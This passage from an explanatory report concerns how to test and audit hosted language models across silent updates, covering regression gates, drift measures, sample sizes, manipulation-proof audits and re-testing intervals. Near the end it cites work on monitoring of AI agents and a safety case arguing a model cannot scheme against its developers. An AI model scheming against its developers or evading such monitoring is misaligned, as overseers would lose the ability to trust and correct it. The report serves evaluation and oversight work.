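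Small changes can also add up. A rule might require a new assessment when accuracy falls by 5 points. If the maker compares each version only with the one before, four updates that each lower accuracy by 2 points would take it from 90% to 82% without triggering the rule. Comparing each version with the one originally assessed would trigger it at the third update, when accuracy reaches 84%. CERRE suggests a periodic check for such accumulation, but acknowledges that this would add to the burden on companies.

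A company usually has to test a change to find out whether it is small, so a threshold can spare it the paperwork and the outside review but not the testing. The threshold works only if the tests cover whatever has changed, and OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o in April 2025 did not.

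## Testing each update before relying on it

A company that builds on a hosted model can test each version against its own needs and refuse the ones that fail, without waiting for a law to require a new assessment. *Test Before You Deploy*, an April 2026 paper by Chishti and colleagues, proposes a way to do this. It treats the model like any other outside software component, which developers normally upgrade only after testing.

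### Contracts, grouped tests and gates

The proposal starts with a production contract, which states in measurable terms what the model must do in one application. The developer then writes a regression suite, a fixed set of tests run on every version to find anything that has stopped working. The suite groups its prompts by the kind of harm a failure would cause and scores each group separately. A compatibility gate compares the scores with the contract and holds back the new version if any group falls short.

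In the paper's example, an assistant writes code for servers. More than 95% of its database code must pass the tests, its output in JSON (a structured format that other programs read) must always be valid, and security checks must find no violations. A new model version could write better database code, raise the overall average and still fail because one in fifty of its JSON outputs is invalid. The team would then adapt its prompts, change the workflow or switch to a fallback, and test again.

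Separate scores also make small faults easier to find. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a mild loss of quality confined to one topic. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected the loss, but one that averaged over all topics never did, even when an expensive model judged 30% of the answers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running the test suite whenever the model version, the prompts or the underlying documents change, and checking for broken rules rather than different wording.

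Chishti and colleagues tried their method by hand on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, using 25 prompts about authentication, data validation and structured output. Most of the problems involved structured output. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its results in extra metadata. Such faults would break an application but barely change an average score. However, the trial compared models with different names rather than updates under a single name, and it didn't test the method as a gate for a working application. The researchers also acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition.

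The trial's only hint of a silent update was the database function that passed one day and failed the next. One such case is very weak evidence. If an unchanged model gets the function wrong 10% of the time and is run five times a day, about 24% of pairs of consecutive days will have no failures on the first day and at least one on the second.

A better way to check a gate is to plant a known fault and see whether the gate blocks it. In *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), researchers removed key safety instructions from a system that handles support tickets. Compliance with policy fell by 97 and 93 percentage points on two sets of 60 tickets, and the gate blocked the altered system both times. It also blocked a version with skewed routing, although compliance on one of the sets had fallen by only 2 points, or about one ticket in 60. A gate this strict might also block an unchanged system by chance.

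### Staying on the old version

A developer can block an update that fails testing only while the provider still offers the previous version. With a fixed snapshot, the developer can test the successor while customers stay on the old model, until the provider retires it. If the application calls an alias, customers may encounter a fault before the developer's tests detect it. Developers can't block a silent update because there is no new version to decline, as when Anthropic's servers began dropping likely tokens in August 2025.

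In such cases the gate only alerts the developer, who has to adapt the prompts or use a fallback. A fallback from another provider must have passed the contract beforehand, and it can also change silently. An open-weight model on the company's own machines avoids that risk, though it may be less capable.

Even when the old version is available, the gate may use the wrong test. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, distinguish a failure to detect harm from evidence that a version is acceptable. Let *D̂* be the measured change in score, *σ* its standard error and *ε* the largest fall the developer will tolerate. The two rules for release are

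$$\text{no detected harm: } \hat D + 1.645\,\sigma \ge -\varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{non-inferiority: } \hat D - 1.645\,\sigma \ge -\varepsilon.$$

A smaller test has a larger *σ*, which makes the no-detected-harm rule easier to pass and the non-inferiority rule harder. Suppose the true score has fallen by 0.20, the tolerance is 0.05 and *σ* is 0.10. This version would pass the no-detected-harm rule 56% of the time and the non-inferiority rule less than 0.1% of the time. In a simulation with 32 groups of 512 tests each, one group's score had fallen by 0.022, just over the tolerance of 0.02. That version passed the no-detected-harm rule in 99.7% of trials and a non-inferiority test in 2.6%.

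The stricter rule needs a lot of data. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to models trained on a small public dataset of digits, it kept the old model every time, even when the update had improved average accuracy. A developer can't keep using an old version that is about to be retired. If the developer edits the prompts after a failure, the repaired version needs fresh tests, because rerunning the same ones until something passes makes it more likely that a harmful version will pass by chance. In a simulation with 100 harmful candidates tested on the same data, at least one passed 97.5% of the time.

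### Counting changed outcomes

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define a simple drift statistic for two consecutive versions:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\left[g_t(x)\neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Here *x* is a request drawn from those the application receives, and *g*ₜ(*x*) is what version *t* does with it, such as answering it, declining it or passing it to a person. A tester estimates *D* as the share of requests in the regression suite whose outcome differs between versions.

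Suppose a company tests a customer service assistant on 1,000 saved requests and an update changes the outcome for 40 of them, so *D* is 4%. If the assistant used to approve 40 doubtful refunds and now passes them to a person, the update is an improvement. The reverse change could be expensive, but *D* would still be 4%. *D* can also be zero even if the updated assistant quotes the wrong deadline for returns in every reply, because the outcome is "answer" both before and after the update.

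The tester therefore has to read *D* alongside a correctness score and look at the requests whose answers changed. The correctness score alone isn't enough, because answers that became wrong can be offset by others that became right. The tester also needs *D* for two runs of an unchanged version as a baseline.

A single drift figure also isn't enough to decide how to respond to an update, because different kinds of change can call for opposite responses. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) considers updates to models that grade text. If the new version gives most texts the same mark, the developer shouldn't use it. If all its marks have moved by a similar amount, a correction based on known examples may be enough. If it ranks the texts differently, the developer has to grade the old work again or stay on the old version.

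### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose the old version fails on 1% of requests and the tester wants to know whether the new one fails on 2%. The tester can use the same standard as Kaplan's drift test, 80% power at the 5% significance level. With failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of prompts for each version is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84\times 0.0295}{0.0001} \approx 2{,}300.$$

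Larger differences take fewer prompts to detect. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports a similar calculation, in which distinguishing 50% from 57% took 796 observations per condition.

The prompts have to be independent. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to base sample sizes on independent units, such as distinct prompts, rather than the raw number of answers. Running 100 prompts 23 times each produces 2,300 answers but covers only 100 situations.

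Giving both versions the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. In the best case, the new version fails wherever the old one did and on another 1% of prompts. Six new failures with no old ones corrected would be statistically significant, and about 800 prompts give an 80% chance of finding at least six. The reduction is smaller if the failures vary from run to run.

For rarer failures, the numbers grow quickly:

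| Failure rate, old → new | Prompts per version to detect the doubling | Tests without any failure to rule out the new rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% → 2% | 2,300 | 150 |
| 0.1% → 0.2% | 23,500 | 1,500 |
| 0.01% → 0.02% | 235,000 | 15,000 |

The last column uses the rule of three, which *Bellman Language Models* (2026) applies to the related problem of deciding when to stop collecting conversations. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Testing therefore cannot confirm that a model meets a contract that requires valid JSON every time. Forty clean tests show only that the failure rate is probably below 7.5%. The rule assumes that future requests resemble the tests, so the count has to restart when the mix of tasks changes. It should also restart after an update, because clean results from the old model are no evidence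 about the new one.

Severe failures may be far too rare for an ordinary test suite to measure. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports 8 failures in 100,000 runs of one task by a fine-tuned model. At that rate, a suite of 2,300 tests has only a 17% chance of producing a failure, but a service that handles a million such requests a day would fail on about 80 of them.

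*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) partly addresses the problem that small tests can miss rare harmful outputs. The researchers estimate how likely the model is to produce the harmful output for each test query, even when that probability is tiny. They use these estimates to forecast the highest probability to expect among the much larger number of queries in real use. This takes far fewer queries than waiting for failures to occur, but a tester would have to repeat the forecast after an update.

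A developer can also limit the damage without measuring the rate. Abbas and colleagues recommend separating what a model writes from what it may do, so that an assistant could draft a reply about a refund but not issue the refund without a separate check. That check still works after a silent update if it doesn't depend on the same model.

### What an audit guarantees after the model changes

The developer's tests so far have been for accidental changes, but an auditor may also have to consider whether a provider will show one model during the audit and use another afterwards. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies this problem for models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. The auditor asks for decisions on a set of applicants *S* and uses them to estimate a property *μ*, here the difference in approval rates between two groups. After the audit,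 the company may switch to any model that gives the same answers on *S*, because repeating the questions wouldn't expose the switch.

Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays accurate whichever of those models the company chooses:

$$\max_{h\,\in\,\mathcal H(h^*,S)} |\mu(h)-\hat\mu| \le \varepsilon$$

Here *h*\* is the audited model, *μ̂* the auditor's estimate, *ε* the permitted error, and 𝓗(*h*\*, *S*) the set of models of the declared type that agree with *h*\* on *S*. A random sample can give an accurate estimate of *μ* and still fail this test, because the company can change its decisions for everyone outside the sample.

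Well-chosen questions reveal more about a model when its declared type is simple. Suppose a lender approves everyone above some income. If it rejects an applicant earning $29,900 and approves one earning $30,000, those two answers determine nearly all its other decisions. Two answers would reveal much less about a more flexible model.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, considered models flexible enough to fit any data. The answer for one applicant then places no limit on the answer for another. If the auditor checks a share *a*₁ of one group and *a*₀ of the other, the gap in approval rates after a switch can lie anywhere in a range of width

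$$2-(a_1+a_0).$$

The gap can only be between −1 and 1, so a width of 2 means the audit has ruled nothing out. Checking 10% of each group leaves a width of 1.8. The formula depends on how many people the auditor checks from each group, not which ones, so no strategy for choosing them can beat random sampling. In experiments that audited 10% of each dataset, a company using simple linear models could vary the gap very little on the larger datasets. With the most flexible models, it could vary the gap across almost the full range on two of the three datasets.

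Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much a gap between groups can widen after an audit. Suppose a lender approves half of 1,000 men and half of 1,000 women. Even if an auditor checks the 200 applicants whose decisions are most useful for preventing manipulation, the lender could later approve 90% of the men and 10% of the women without changing any decision the auditor checked. In experiments with real classifiers, less manipulation was possible than the theory allows, because the theory assumes a company with unlimited computing power.

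These proofs concern classifiers with a finite set of inputs, so they don't apply exactly to chatbots. But a language model accepts so many possible prompts that any audit covers almost none of them, so an old audit can't rule out a deliberate switch. It is better evidence about ordinary retraining, because a provider that isn't trying to cheat has no reason to preserve the audited answers while changing everything else.

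Testing with new random questions gives an unbiased estimate of how the current model behaves, if the provider can't recognise the audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proposes a protocol in which the provider has to answer a large set of questions without learning which ones the auditor will use. A provider that wants to hide unfairness then has to falsify many more answers, which makes it easier to catch.

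Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, argue that manipulation-proofness is too restrictive. Questions that determine the property may also determine nearly the whole model, which would prevent useful updates. They propose that the company tell the auditor which kinds of model it might use next, and that the auditor identify those that keep the property at its audited value. This resembles the change plans for medical devices. It allows improvements but depends on the company disclosing its plans, which doesn't happen when an update is silent.

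### How far scores move between releases

Ordinary updates can change safety scores substantially, even when no one intends to deceive. *The Moving Target*, a July 2026 audit by Fan, Li and colleagues, compared three successive releases in each of four open-weight families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). Every model received the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, which cover truthfulness, social bias, stereotypes, toxic language and needless refusals, and each question came in three prompt formats.

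Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one release to the next. Under the researchers' assumptions, chance alone would have produced an average change of about 2.2 points. Scores fell in 47.5% of the comparisons, so a later release was little more likely to raise a score than to lower it. Qwen's truthfulness score rose from 42.5% to 51.3%, then fell to 24.7%.

The size of that drop is somewhat uncertain. One prompt format required an explanation before the answer, but the researchers cut off every reply after 64 tokens, so a wordier model might not have reached its final choice. The researchers also used non-standard versions of four of the five benchmarks and tested no model with more than 12 billion parameters (learned weights). Fan and colleagues exclude larger models and closed APIs from their conclusions.

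Within those limits, they recommend publishing every score with the test date and the exact checkpoint (the saved weights), identified by a hash or release date. Users of a closed model can't hash its weights, so they have to record the model identifier, settings and date instead.

Fan and colleagues decline to recommend re-testing at a fixed interval because their data are organised by release, and the gaps between releases ranged from zero to nine months. Two Yi models of different sizes came out at the same time, and their scores differed by 8.9 points on average. Mistral's last two releases were about five months apart and differed by 3.8 points. This evidence supports re-testing each materially new release, but it doesn't support any particular number of months between tests.

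### Expiry dates, triggers and continuous sampling

A fixed expiry date is still useful when nobody announces the releases. It is easy to plan for, and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that annual reviews are standard in many industries. But a change could go unnoticed until the next test. Monitoring of 189 endpoints found an average of 0.86 changes per endpoint a year, which implies about a 35% chance that an endpoint changes within six months. With a six-month expiry date, if the endpoint changes, the old result stays in use for another three months on average. In the other 65% of cases, the tester repeats the work on an unchanged system.

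Running the full test suite only when a monitor detects a change avoids most of that waste, and the monitor costs at most a few dollars a year. But such monitors can miss faults that affect few requests, and harmless hardware changes can set them off. Even a reliable alarm doesn't show how much of an assessment to repeat. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds no consensus on what should trigger a new certification, and recommends testing each claim as often as the part of the system it depends on tends to change.

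Continuous sampling scores the answers that real users receive, so it covers requests that nobody thought to put in a test suite. Li's figures allow a rough cost comparison. Judging one answer with a strong model costs about $0.0016, so judging a suite of 2,300 answers costs less than $4, not counting the cost of generating them. Judging every answer from a service with 10,000 requests a day would cost about $5,700 a year. Li's system uses a cheaper model to judge every answer and the strong model to judge a sample, which lowers the annual cost to about $3,600, or $1,200 in a less sensitive version.

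The judge is often a hosted model too, and it can change silently. Li therefore has it regularly re-score a fixed set of answers that people have already marked. If its scores on those answers shift, the judge has changed. When Li replaced the judge with another Gemini model, the system correctly identified the judge as the source of the change in all 60 runs. An ordinary significance test, rerun after each new score, raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, so Li uses a test designed for repeated checks.

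| Approach | Main cost | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed expiry date | A full test each time, even if nothing has changed | Changes between tests |
| Re-test after a detected change | A cheap monitor, plus a full test after each alarm | Changes the monitor can't see |
| Continuous sampling | A steady bill for judging, and access to users' conversations | Faults the judge doesn't recognise, and very rare failures |

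For most applications, a cheap monitor seems the best value, with an expiry date on the earlier assessment as a backstop. Continuous sampling is worth paying for where mistakes have serious consequences and a judge can recognise them.

Expert assessments cost far more than automated tests. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) describe in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* how one METR evaluator spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing how the company monitors its own AI agents. They argue that such findings can't give lasting assurance because internal systems change so quickly, and they recommend a continuous presence with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Until that is feasible, they would accept periodic reviews with follow-ups after serious incidents or material changes.

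*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) which claimed that a model lacked the abilities needed to scheme against its developers. The reviewers note that some of those abilities also make a product more useful, so the developer will be working to add them. They want a safety case to justify how long it remains valid and to name the observed behaviour that would invalidate it sooner.
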